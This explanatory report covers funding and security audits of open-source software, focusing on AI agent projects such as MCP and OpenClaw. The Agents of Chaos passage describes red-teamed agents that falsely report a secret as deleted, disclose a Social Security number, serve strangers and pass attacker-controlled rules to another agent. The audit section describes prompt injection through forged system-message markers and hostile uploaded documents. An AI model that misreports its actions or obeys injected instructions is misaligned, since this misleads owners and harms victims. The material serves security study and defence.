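Researchers have tried to test whether money helps. The study by Meyers and Brackett, published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, took 1,000 packages each from PyPI, a registry for Python, and npm, one for JavaScript. A program looked for signs of six kinds of general funding, meaning money that did not have to go on security. Another program, OpenSSF's Scorecard, gave each project a mark from zero to ten for its security practices, such as whether its developers used fuzzing or signed their releases. The full results from DFRLab (2024), the Atlantic Council's research lab, include these average marks:

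| Funding found | Python packages | npm packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an individual | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an organization | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

Every kind of funding in the table was associated with significantly higher scores among Python packages. Among npm packages, this was true only of Open Collective (a fundraising platform) and GitHub sponsorship of an organization, and funded packages as a whole scored slightly lower than unfunded ones. Python packages with two funders averaged 6.41, compared with 5.25 for those with one, but only 60 packages had two funders and only five had four.

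The npm results for Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its business customers, show why the overall marks need careful interpretation. Its projects scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on the security policy check, but their overall marks hardly differed. Tidelift's terms require a policy, and a file with the right name is enough to pass. Maintainers therefore probably did what Tidelift paid them to do, which may or may not have made the software safer.

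The study cannot show that funding caused the higher scores, because a project with several active maintainers has more people both to apply for grants and to review code. A software foundation might also have brought a project both money and better practices. Scorecard measures practices rather than flaws, so a project that spent a grant on an audit and fixed ten serious bugs might still get the same score.

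Meyers and Brackett also describe Tidelift's research on 26 of its projects, which it paid specifically to improve their Scorecard marks. Over twenty months their marks rose steadily, while those of other packages stayed flat or fell. This is better evidence that the money came before the improvement, but the group was small, Tidelift was evaluating its own product, and it is unclear how it chose the comparison projects. When Tidelift asked the maintainers whether they would continue the work without the payments, 55% were neutral or unlikely to continue.

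The most careful attempt to measure the effect of funding came in July 2026. Domenech Burin, a data scientist at Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, studied twelve code repositories from four projects the agency had funded, including curl and PyPI. Domenech Burin estimated how each repository would have developed without the money by combining the histories of 62 similar unfunded repositories, weighted to match the funded repository's past. Funding raised the number of code changes by about 144% and accepted change requests by about 176%, though with wide margins of error. New issues, which include bug reports and feature requests, rose by 249%.

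The numbers of contributors, closed issues and releases did not rise significantly. Releases were estimated to be a little under half fewer than expected, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance. That estimate is shaky because the model matched the projects' earlier release patterns poorly. A drop would still matter for security, since most users receive a fix only when a project publishes a release. Domenech Burin concludes that the money got existing developers to do more but did not solve the shortage of maintainers. Marquess had the same problem in 2014, when he had paying customers but nobody free to serve them.

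None of these studies counted successful attacks or flaws that remained in the code, so whether general funding reduces either is still unknown. Meyers and Brackett thought the evidence was better for money aimed directly at security, and cited a 2006–2009 US Department of Homeland Security programme to harden open-source projects. They also warned funders against defining the problem as too little funding, because then any grant counts as a success.

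### Audits and salaries

Most of the money came after a failure, and the software that had just failed was among the first to get it. OpenSSL got an audit in the Initiative's first round and another from Alpha-Omega nine years later. This makes some sense, because a widely used library remains important after its first disaster, and companies approve payments more easily when they have just seen the danger. But a project whose flaws nobody has exploited yet is less likely to get money, even if it needs an audit more.

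The three cases also suggest that audits and paid maintainers help with different problems. A specialist who spent a week on Log4j's handling of outside text might have questioned the lookup feature, which was in the code for eight years, but the same week spent on xz in 2023 would have been wasted. A paid maintainer can respond to reports, check new contributors and publish fixes after an audit ends. Paid maintainers still can't replace outside experts, since OpenSSL's own team reviewed and approved the Heartbleed code. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) recommends combining targeted security grants with general funding for maintenance.

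*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) cites research suggesting that a program's growing size, complexity and accumulated shortcuts may affect its quality more than the number of people working on it. If so, a funder might get more security by paying a maintainer to remove old features, such as Log4j's lookup feature, than by paying for new ones.

### Where agent software differs

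OpenSSL was over fifteen years old when Heartbleed became public, whereas MCP is about two years old. Funders often identify critical software by counting how many other packages depend on it. Domenech Burin, for example, drew comparison projects from OpenSSF's list of a million projects ranked this way. That method suits libraries such as xz, but users usually install a tool server or skill directly, without any other package importing it. A mail server that thousands of agents use could therefore rank below an obscure date-formatting library.

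Agent software also changes faster than OpenSSL or Log4j. An audit that found Heartbleed or the Log4j lookup flaw would have been useful for years because the surrounding code stayed in use for so long, but an audit of a tool server may be out of date by the next version. One-off grants therefore suit agents less well than they suited encryption libraries, which strengthens the case for paying someone to work on the software long term.

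Jia Tan spent almost a year and a half earning the right to publish releases of xz. An attacker who wants to copy Tan may not need as long, because anybody can publish a new tool server under their own name in the official MCP Registry, which does not scan the code. The attacker would still have to persuade people to install it.

The most hopeful difference is that companies with money back some of the agent software. OpenSSL depended on one man without a regular job, while Anthropic created MCP and a venture-funded company develops LangChain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also help fund Alpha-Omega, according to the Linux Foundation. These companies can assign engineers to a problem within days, without waiting for fifteen others to agree on a fund. But their money does little to help tool servers and skills that belong to others, many of which have a single unpaid author, as xz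 did.

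## Who sponsors audits of agent software, and what have the audits found?

A maintainer who writes a tool server alone is unlikely to have $20,000 for an audit, and the project may not have a bank account. A sponsor can pay instead, usually a foundation or a fund that large technology companies finance. Sponsors pay for dozens of audits of open-source software every year, but very few have covered agent software. The broadest was a brief review, begun in late 2024, of 25 AI projects, only a handful of which were agent software.

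### How a sponsored audit works

Several large sponsors use an intermediary, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a four-person non-profit from Chicago. Its managing director, Montazery, said in a talk in early 2026 that they do so partly because no one can order open-source maintainers, who may work for different employers or for nobody, to answer an auditor's questions. When a company audits its own software, the manager who pays for the audit can also tell the programmers to cooperate. Somebody also has to find suitable security firms, compare their bids, sign contracts and pay invoices. Montazery thinks this administrative work is why such audits are not more common.

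OSTIF starts by asking whether the maintainers want an audit. Its founder, Derek Zimmer, offered a free review to the developers of vLLM, a program that runs AI models and handles requests to them from other software, in a forum post titled *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. If the maintainers agree, they and OSTIF decide which parts of the code the auditors will examine and how. OSTIF then invites bids from security firms and picks a team with relevant experience. For an audit of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, it used a lead researcher whose doctorate was on LLVM. The auditors report flaws to the maintainers as they find them and help to fix them, and OSTIF publishes the results.

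OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025 and worked with ten funders, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The auditors reported 231 findings that affected security. Maintainers fixed over 98% of them, including all those the auditors rated medium or worse, but the fix rate doesn't show how many flaws the auditors missed. Montazery puts OSTIF's totals for its first ten years at more than 20,000 hours of expert review, close to 200 projects and over 800 vulnerabilities. That is roughly 100 hours per project and one vulnerability for every 25 hours.

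A good audit also leaves the project with ways to keep testing. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) describes an audit of Volcano, which schedules large computing jobs. The auditors made ten findings, one of them serious, wrote a threat model and connected the project to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs fuzz tests continuously. These tests can catch new bugs in versions released after the audit, which would be useful for agent software because it changes quickly.

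### Who chooses the projects

Montazery said that the organizations paying for audits typically decide which projects OSTIF reviews. He said people sometimes spend more time and money discussing what to audit than they would need to start on the projects they already agree on. OSTIF has gained some influence over the choice as it has grown, and he hopes it will eventually have a fund for small projects that do not look important. He gave xz as an example, since few people had heard of it before the backdoor.

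Sponsors select projects in different ways. Amazon Web Services (AWS) paid for ten audits in 2022 and 2023, including one of Boost, a collection of programming libraries. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts cloud software such as Kubernetes, expects a project to complete an audit and fix the problems found before it can reach the foundation's highest maturity level. This gives maintainers a reason to cooperate and means the foundation doesn't have to argue over each project's merits, but it helps only the projects that CNCF hosts.

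Alpha-Omega accepts applications from any open-source project, foundation or shared service. It used to consider them as they arrived but now runs four twelve-week rounds a year. Applicants send a short form in the first month. Those that fit the programme spend the second month planning the work with Alpha-Omega's security experts, and Alpha-Omega decides which to fund and pays the grants in the third. Applicants have to explain why their code is critical to other software and what the grant would change.

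Agent software can qualify under these rules, but maintainers of tool servers may struggle to show that theirs does, because other packages rarely depend on tool servers. The timetable is also slow for software that changes as quickly as agents do. A maintainer who applied in January would receive the money in March, and the audit would start only after that.

### What an audit costs

Alpha-Omega spent over $7 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. More than $3.5 million paid for security engineers at large open-source foundations, and $1.75 million went to package registries. Another $1.25 million, about 18% of the year's spending, paid for over 60 audits, an average of about $20,000 each.

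Other programmes have paid quite different prices. The OpenSSL figure and the grant for 25 projects come from Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients*, and the others come from OSTIF's accounts of its work:

| Sponsor and work | Total | Audits or projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, grant to OSTIF for reviews, 2024 | $300,000 | 25 | $12,000 |
| Alpha-Omega, all audits, 2025 | $1.25 million | over 60 | about $20,000 |
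| CNCF, 2025 | over $500,000 | 13 | about $38,000 |
| Eclipse Foundation | $150,000 | 3 | $50,000 |
| AWS, 2022–2023 | about $740,000 | 10 | $74,000 |
| Alpha-Omega, OpenSSL, 2023 | $127,000 | 1 | $127,000 |

The CNCF average is approximate because some of the 13 audits were still in progress.

Most of the variation probably reflects how much work the sponsor bought. The OpenSSL grant paid for eight engineer-weeks from Trail of Bits, at almost $16,000 a week. At that rate, $20,000 would pay one engineer for a little over six working days. That is enough time to examine a small tool server closely, but not to read all of a large agent framework and run it with several models and sets of permissions.

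Scope greatly affects the price of an audit. One security firm quoted $143,000 to audit an Eclipse Foundation project without guidance on what to examine. After OSTIF defined the scope and obtained a discount, the audit cost $71,000. OSTIF presents the difference as a saving, and part of it surely was, but a narrower scope can also mean less testing. Montazery acknowledges that tight budgets usually force audits to concentrate on a project's riskiest parts. With more money, he would also have auditors look for maintainers close to burnout and for ways an outsider could trick them, both of which mattered in the xz case.

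These prices may soon change, because most of them date from before AI models could do much of the searching for flaws. At the time of his talk, Montazery still thought AI was doing open-source security more harm than good because it produced so many false reports. By mid-2026, OSTIF was preparing a public policy on how its audit teams use AI, according to its communications manager, Woeste (2026). If AI makes searching cheaper, a $20,000 audit could cover more code, but people would still have to confirm each flaw and agree on a fix with the maintainers.

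### The $12.5 million of March 2026

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. It named seven donors: Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. AWS put its share at $2.5 million. The announcement doesn't give the other companies' shares or how long the money has to last. The sum is large for this field, since Alpha-Omega had awarded just over $20 million in total by then.

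Alpha-Omega wants to use the money to help critical projects find and fix exploitable flaws quickly with AI, without burdening their maintainers with false alarms. It also wants at least 10,000 critical projects to have advanced AI security tools before attackers can easily get such tools, and at least 100,000 maintainers to know about them and be able to use them well.

These targets are too large for the money to go mainly to audits. If Alpha-Omega divided the $12.5 million among 10,000 projects, each would get $1,250, enough for about three hours of an auditor's time at the OpenSSL rate. The plan therefore depends on software and training that many projects can share. After Log4Shell, OpenSSF also found shared tools easier to deliver than reviews of individual projects. Alpha-Omega says it will judge success by whether maintainers reduce risk and fix serious flaws faster. But its two numerical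 targets count the projects and people it reaches, so it could meet both without making any particular program safer.

In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams, which receive more and more machine-generated reports. He thought OpenSSF had the people and projects to help maintainers sort through them. AWS says its contribution is meant to help maintainers confirm and fix real flaws and filter out poor reports.

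The donors include several companies whose models run inside agents, but none of the three aims is to test agent software. Under the plan, AI is mainly a tool for finding flaws in all kinds of open-source code. An agent framework could be one of the 10,000 critical projects, and its maintainers would then get better tools for finding conventional bugs. But that support wouldn't pay anyone to run the complete agent and test whether a hostile email can take control of it.

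### GitHub pays maintainers to learn

Agent projects have benefited more from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund. GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, started the fund in November 2024 with money from partners that now include Microsoft, Shopify, Stripe and American Express. Under the terms in GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project gets $10,000: $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six months and after a year. Maintainers learn to write threat models, secure their code and handle reports of flaws, and they can ask GitHub's security staff questions for a year.

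The two agent projects in the first two sessions were CAMEL-AI, a framework for building groups of agents that work together, and AutoGPT, one of the earliest popular agent programs. AutoGPT's team entered with GravitasML, a small parser for model output. The fourth session, in 2026, included LangChain and Deep Agents, a related library for agents that carry out longer tasks. It also included two tool servers: n8n-MCP, which helps agents build automated workflows, and Serena, which helps coding agents search and edit large programs. OpenClaw took part as well. GitHub invited it because it was the fastest-growing project on the site and its maintainers wanted to improve its security. OpenClaw has other backers, but $10,000 may be the largest security grant that a tool server with a small team ever gets.

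These seven projects stand to receive a total of $70,000. GitHub says the $10,000 for each project works out to about $500 an hour, which implies about 20 hours of a maintainer's work. Several maintainers said a longer course would have been too much, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*. This fits the experience of OpenSSL and other projects, which were limited more by people's time than by funding.

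The fund pays developers to examine their own software rather than paying outsiders to attack it. During the course, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a plan for responding to incidents, turned on more of GitHub's security tools and checked the automated workflows in their repository. AutoGPT's team set up CodeQL, GitHub's program for finding dangerous patterns in source code, to check every proposed change, and listed 28 further tasks. These improvements make it harder to slip malicious code into a release and easier to publish a fix quickly, but they don't measure how often a hidden instruction in an email succeeds.

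CAMEL-AI's *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain* gives the most detailed account of what an agent project gained. The team says threat modelling had seemed abstract until the course taught them a systematic method. They turned on CodeQL, fixed the few problems it flagged, and published instructions for reporting flaws. They also strengthened the controls that require human approval for an agent's risky actions, which could limit the damage from a prompt injection. They left the injection problem itself for later research.

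GitHub's evidence that the fund works is limited. Maintainers in the first two sessions fixed over 1,100 vulnerabilities that CodeQL detected, and GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports 191 new CVE numbers across 138 projects after three sessions. But GitHub doesn't say how many of the CodeQL detections an attacker could have exploited, or how many the maintainers would have fixed anyway. It also reports that 99% of projects finished the third session with GitHub's core security features turned on, but this partly measures the use of its own products. Tidelift's payments similarly produced security policies because its terms required them.

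Training can prevent flaws that an audit would only find later. Log4j's maintainers attended one of the first training sessions, and one of them thought Log4Shell might never have happened if the course had existed five years earlier. An agent framework's maintainers could take training to learn how to design permissions well, and an outsider could then check whether the design withstands an attack.

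### Four hours on each of 25 AI projects

The closest thing to a broad independent audit of agent software is a review by the security company Ada Logics, done with funding from Alpha-Omega and support from OSTIF. Korczynski and Korczynski report that they began in late 2024 and chose 25 open-source projects for their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to people building AI software. The largest category was tools for training models, with eight projects. The company Hugging Face had produced eight of the 25. The projects had between 1,900 and 172,000 GitHub stars, and many had gained tens of thousands within a few months.

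The auditors looked at how each project worked as well as at its code. They found these practices and problems:

| Practice or problem | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ran no static security analysis | 19 |
| Had no security policy | 16 |
| Had no automatic updates for dependencies | 14 |
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had 100 or more such dependencies | 5 |
| Consistently had two other maintainers approve each change | 0 |
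| Had flaws with CVE numbers from the previous two years | 13 |

Static security analysis means scanning source code with a program such as CodeQL. Only one of the six projects that had such a tool ran it on every change. A security policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw privately. Without one, a researcher who finds a way to hijack an agent may have no safe way to reach the maintainers. Two of the 25 projects were so inactive that nobody was answering questions.

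Some of these figures may exaggerate the danger. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code, which users would probably update before running it in production. An attacker could still target developers while they tried the examples. Requiring two independent approvals is also a demanding standard, and a project with a single maintainer cannot meet it.

The auditors found no sign of earlier security work on the 12 projects without recent CVE numbers, so those projects may have lacked them only because nobody had looked for flaws. Someone who compares two agent frameworks by counting their published flaws could therefore easily choose the less secure one.

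### The flaws they found

The auditors then read each project's code for four hours, concentrating on the kinds of flaw in a well-known list of dangers for AI applications. They found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities, or one for every ten hours of reading, compared with one for every 25 hours across all OSTIF's work. The two rates count different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that even a very short review is worthwhile when nobody has examined a program before.

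In one finding, an ordinary programming mistake made prompt injection possible. The application joined several messages into a single text before sending it to the model. Special markers showed where each message began and ended, and whether it came from a user or from the system, whose instructions the model was meant to give more weight. The application did not remove these markers from text that users typed, so an attacker could type the marker that ends a user's message, then the one that begins a system message, and then an instruction. In the auditors' example, the instruction told the model to persuade the victim to send money, and the model received it as if the application's developers had written it.

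This flaw resembles SQL injection more than most prompt injection does. The programmers could fix it by removing or neutralising the markers in users' text, so that nobody could forge a system message. The model might still follow a persuasive instruction in an ordinary user message, but the instruction would no longer carry the authority of a system message. An auditor who reads the code can find mistakes like this in a few hours, and a maintainer can fix them for every user.

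The auditors also found a problem that had no such fix and did not come from any particular line of code. One application let people upload documents and ask a model about them, and its developers intended it to work with files from strangers. By putting hostile text in one file, the auditors got the model to give harmful health advice, ignore other documents and make recommendations that contradicted them. Korczynski and Korczynski concluded that no available mechanism could prevent such attacks when harmful and harmless files are mixed. The application could still warn its users or limit what the model can do after reading a suspicious file.

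Two more of the ten flaws involved data that an application downloaded to train a model or to place in its context window. The applications did not check that the data matched what its publisher had released, so someone who took over the server could replace the data with hostile text. Package managers commonly guard against this by checking a digital signature or a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. None of the 25 projects checked either one.

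Fuzzing produced the most bugs. Two projects already had fuzz tests but did not run them continuously. The auditors added tests to a third, which was written in a language that lets programs misuse memory, and connected it to OSS-Fuzz. Those tests found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of which affected security. Continuous fuzzing of one project therefore found about as many security flaws as the AI-focused reading of all 25. The comparison slightly favors fuzzing because the tests kept running after the auditors had left, which is also the main advantage of fuzz tests.

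### How much of this was agent software?

Korczynski and Korczynski classed only two of the 25 projects as AI agents, AutoGPT and AgentGPT. Two others, LangChain and LlamaIndex, are libraries for building agents. Counting generously, one might also include these libraries, Flowise, a visual tool for building AI applications, and the coding assistant gpt-engineer, for a total of six. None of the 25 was an MCP tool server. MCP was brand new when the review began, and OpenClaw did not exist yet.

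The review probably cost $300,000, the amount Alpha-Omega granted OSTIF in 2024. The grant matches the review in year and number of projects, although the grant list does not name the projects. If so, the average cost was $12,000 per project, and the share for agent software was between $24,000 and $72,000, depending on which projects count as agent software. In 2025, Alpha-Omega spent about a hundred times the higher figure on open-source security of all kinds.

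Users of these projects can learn little from the report about their own risk. The auditors named the 25 projects but, to protect confidentiality, did not say which flaws they found in which project, so someone choosing between LangChain and LlamaIndex cannot tell whether either had any. The auditors did not arrange the reviews with maintainers in advance. They reported each flaw privately, but did not state in the report how many of the ten the projects fixed.

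The snapshot is also two years old. Some of the projects have improved since then; AutoGPT and LangChain both went through GitHub's course. The review is better evidence of how popular AI projects behaved during rapid growth than of the current state of any one of them. A newer project that grows as quickly may well have similar gaps, but confirming that would take another review.

### Audits since then

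The audits that OSTIF and Alpha-Omega announced in 2026 have mostly covered older kinds of software. In spring OSTIF published reviews of four Python libraries: Paramiko, which connects to remote machines, and Requests, urllib3 and CacheControl, which handle web traffic. Its other announcements in the first half of the year included audits of zlib, which compresses data, and CRI-O, which runs software containers. In autumn Alpha-Omega announced results for Mbed-TLS, an encryption library, and described the first comprehensive outside audit of Hex, a package registry. None of these is an agent framework or a tool server. Agents written in Python often use Requests and urllib3, so their users get some indirect benefit.

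The audit of vLLM, which Alpha-Omega announced in October 2026, came closest to being an audit of agent software. Alpha-Omega paid for it, OSTIF managed it, and the security firm X41 D-Sec carried it out. vLLM isn't agent software, but an organization that runs its own model can use vLLM to serve the model to an agent, so vLLM is often part of the same installation.

X41 found a serious flaw when it reviewed vLLM's code, and CERT.UG describes the flaw in its alert on CVE-2026-48746. vLLM was supposed to require a key for any request to an address beginning with "/v1". To identify the address, it relied partly on the request's Host header, which the sender writes. An attacker could put a misleading value in that header to make a protected address look unprotected, and vLLM would answer without checking for the key. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity and affected every release from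 0.3.0 until the developers fixed it in 0.22.0. The details became public in June, four months before Alpha-Omega announced the results of the audit.

This was an ordinary software flaw in a widely used AI program, and finding it took an outsider with time to read the code. Agent frameworks and tool servers also have to check which requests to trust, so similar audits would probably find similar flaws in them. Sponsors may have held back because they expect venture-funded companies such as LangChain's developer to pay for their own tests, but a tool server maintained by one volunteer has no such company behind it. Sponsors may also have held back because agent code changes so fast that a report soon goes out of date. That is a reason to audit small, stable parts, such as the code that checks permissions, and to give maintainers automated tests they can keep running after the audit.

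Sponsors may already be moving in this direction. Woeste wrote in mid-2026 that OSTIF and Alpha-Omega had started working together to identify projects used in AI and improve their security, and that OSTIF had five audits or similar engagements under way. She did not name the five projects, so they could include an agent framework or a tool server.

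## Do the companies and foundations behind agent projects pay for testing?

The organizations behind well-known agent software support testing mostly with staff time and free products, so the total value is hard to know. The $10,000 that OpenClaw gets from GitHub's fund is a small part of its support. A foundation now employs ten people to run the project, and several large companies lend it engineers or give it security tools.

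### Who gives OpenClaw what

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in Vienna in November 2025 as a weekend project. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Steinberger joined OpenAI early in 2026, and by that summer the project had become an American non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation and a post by Steinberger on the OpenClaw blog list these contributions, among others:

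| Backer | Money | Staff | Products and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Largest donor | | A research institute for agents |
| OpenAI | Major donor | A team led by Steinberger | Use of its models; Codex Security, which looks for flaws in code |
| Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company | Major donors | | |
| Tencent | | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub | A direct line to its own security team for sharing flaws |
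| Red Hat | | A team that includes a core maintainer | |
| NVIDIA | | Engineering time | OpenShell, a restricted environment for running agents |
| Microsoft | | Engineers who contribute code | |
| Blacksmith | | | Computers for running automated tests |

The foundation's announcement gives no amounts. The staff list has six engineers and four people who handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring. None of their job titles mentions security, although the chief architect, Vincent Koc, told GitHub that he first got Steinberger's attention by working on security. The only people the two posts describe as working full time on security are from Tencent, and they also look after stability and the skill registry. Most of the other maintainers have day jobs elsewhere.

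Money is the most flexible of these kinds of support because the foundation can spend it on whatever needs testing most. A company that lends an engineer can assign them to something else next year. A free scanner costs its maker little and can check every change, but somebody still has to read the results and write the fixes.

Companies that give staff time also influence what gets fixed. Atlassian and other business partners pressed for clearer identity boundaries, audit trails and safer handling of passwords. Steinberger writes that most of the recent hardening protects against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never encounter. The project did the work anyway because companies now run OpenClaw in production. OpenSSL's customers also paid mainly for what they needed themselves, but in OpenClaw's case the business users needed better security.

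### What 1,309 reports led to

From 10 January to 30 April 2026, people filed 1,309 security advisories about OpenClaw, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Outsiders can normally see only the published ones, which were fewer than half of the reports the maintainers had to read.

Reports marked critical were less reliable than the rest. The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 critical reports, or 87%, compared with 54% of the others. In one common kind of invalid report, the writer described the agent's ability to run commands as remote code execution, a flaw that lets an outsider run code on someone else's machine. But people install OpenClaw so that it can run commands. Other reports described the risks of an optional mode that was already labelled dangerous, or said that someone who already had the access token could misuse it.

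Steinberger says the maintainers could stop all other work for a security report five times a year, but not fifteen times a day. They most needed a quick way to decide whether a report was valid, so they wrote a security policy that sets out whom the software trusts and which behaviour is intentional. They can close a bad report by pointing to the relevant passage. They also use ClawSweeper, a program that sorts incoming issues and proposed changes.

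Many reports did describe real bugs. The maintainers fixed faulty authentication, ways around the sandbox (which restricts what the agent's commands can reach) and mistakes in the steps where a user approves an action. Steinberger used to publish every release alone, but a foundation employee now shares the job, and each release must pass scripted checks. Automated tests also run complete agent tasks on every proposed change, and passwords and keys no longer have to be in the text the model reads.

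Another change was to move functions out of the core into plugins. A smaller core gives attackers fewer ways in and imports fewer packages that somebody could tamper with. The plugin code still needs testing, though, and a plugin may have fewer maintainers than the core.

Some of the new restrictions made OpenClaw less useful. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the project limited which files an agent could access. At a software company, a product manager might weigh those complaints against the risk of an attack. Steinberger still has the final say on technical questions at OpenClaw, and he works for one of the foundation's largest donors.

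The number of new reports has fallen a lot, and Steinberger attributes this to the hardening. That may be right, but the written policy could also have discouraged weak reports, and some researchers may have moved on to newer targets. Monthly counts of valid and invalid reports would help separate these explanations.

### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

OpenClaw's best-known security controversy was largely about what a policy on intentional behaviour should contain. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in February in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents.

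Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, had an email account, and belonged to a Discord server where its owner and other people could write to it. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers let the agents change their own instructions and run any command, in some cases with full administrator rights.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email and pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email program and lost access to its mail. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still recoverable. In another case, an agent refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email thread. Agents also listed and created files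 for people who had no connection to their owners. One attacker got an agent to save a link to rules the attacker could keep editing, and the agent passed the link to a second agent without being asked.

The paper has eleven such case studies and five in which the agents mostly resisted. For example, an agent refused to help forge an email. Two agents turned away a tester who claimed to be their owner and said the owner's Discord account had been hacked. But they checked the story by asking that same account, so a real hacker could have reassured them.

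The press treated the study as a judgment on OpenClaw. Tangermann covered it for the news site Futurism in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox, yet presented the results as what an ordinary user would get. In his view, OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. If the owner lets other people talk to the agent, they share its access to tools, which he calls "the design, not a hidden auth bug".

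The researchers have conceded part of this. In the February version, they disclosed the unrestricted access but did not say that it differed from OpenClaw's normal settings. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues say that it did. They add that their "homebrewed" system for many users didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people write to an agent directly. They say they wanted to show that such failures were possible, which takes only one example of each, and did not mean to criticise an unfinished product or estimate how often agents fail. But they still ask whether the blame might lie with "the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted shell access", although by their own account they gave it that access themselves.

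Steinberger's account also omits that the agents were in a sandbox of a kind, since each had a separate virtual machine that kept it away from anyone's personal files. According to the paper, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, accounts and services on that computer. The researchers were more careful in that respect than many ordinary users.

Some of the failures would also matter to an owner who shares the agent with nobody. An agent that wrongly reports having deleted something can mislead its owner as easily as it can mislead a stranger. Connecting an agent to a mailbox, as in the example of the supplier's email, lets strangers send it text, however carefully the owner guards its Discord channel. The researchers, like David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, regard this as a structural weakness.

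So an agent that lists files for a stranger may or may not have a flaw, depending on what its makers say it is for. If they intended several people to share it, the maintainers have to write a fix. If they intended it for one person, each company that wants a shared agent has to separate its users' agents and credentials and test the result at its own expense. OpenClaw's policy is based on the second case, which is reasonable for a volunteer project that can't control how people install it. But Steinberger also writes that the project has been hardening OpenClaw for shared use, so it has already taken on some of that work.

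### Companies that sell a product on top

Some companies give away their agent software and earn money from a related product or service. LangChain's developer sells LangSmith, a service for monitoring and testing agents, and n8n sells a hosted version of its workflow automation software. These companies have better reasons to pay for security testing than an unpaid author does. If a company's hosted service runs the same code as the free version, one flaw could expose many paying customers. Large customers may also ask for evidence of testing before they sign a contract.

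A test of the hosted service also covers the company's servers, passwords and staff procedures, and its results may be of little use for judging a copy that someone runs on a laptop. When a company passes an audit, users of the free version therefore need to ask what the auditors examined.

NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with OpenShell, and Microsoft's Scout agents run on OpenClaw technology. Both companies contribute to OpenClaw, so all its users can benefit from any security flaws they find. Other companies may contribute less. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which includes a review of OpenClaw's February code, says that developers of proprietary agents often copy or imitate projects like OpenClaw. Steinberger told GitHub that companies usually maintain their own version instead of contributing their changes.

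### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

MCP has richer backers than OpenClaw. Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The new foundation also took over goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block, and has since added other projects. Its members pay annual dues, which the Agentic AI Foundation publishes. They allow a rough estimate of its income, using the rates for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

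| Level | Members by August 2026 | Dues each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | $2.8 million |
| Gold | 43 | $200,000 | $8.6 million |
| Silver | 162 | $5,000 to $75,000 | $0.8 million to $12.2 million |

The member numbers combine the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement with the new members it reported in February, May and August 2026. At these prices, dues would total $12 million to $24 million a year. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range because many Silver members are small companies, and any discounts would lower it further. Even $12 million is more than Alpha-Omega spent on all kinds of open-source security in 2025.

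Membership dues at the Agentic AI Foundation mostly buy influence and publicity. A Platinum member gets a seat on the governing board, a say in which projects the foundation accepts, and up to six blog posts a year. The foundation also has to pay for its staff and frequent conferences. Its site index, which runs to October 2026, lists no budget, no bug bounty and no audit of MCP's code. The foundation's official MCP certification tests developers' knowledge and does not certify servers.

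Two groups work on security. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*, one group, chaired by people from Runlayer and Google, aims to set an industry benchmark for running agents securely, including methods for adversarial testing. The other, the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, is open to anyone, and its members discuss threats, review proposals that affect security and help get reports to the right people. Good testing methods could save later testers time, but neither group's published responsibilities include paying anyone to use them.

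MCP's official software development kits, or SDKs, are probably the code most worth testing. Developers use these libraries to build tool servers and the programs that connect to them, so a flaw in one kit can end up in many servers. The kits for different programming languages also share designs. When someone reports a flaw in one kit, its maintainers have to check whether others have it too, and they try to publish the fixes together, according to the Model Context Protocol page on reporting vulnerabilities.

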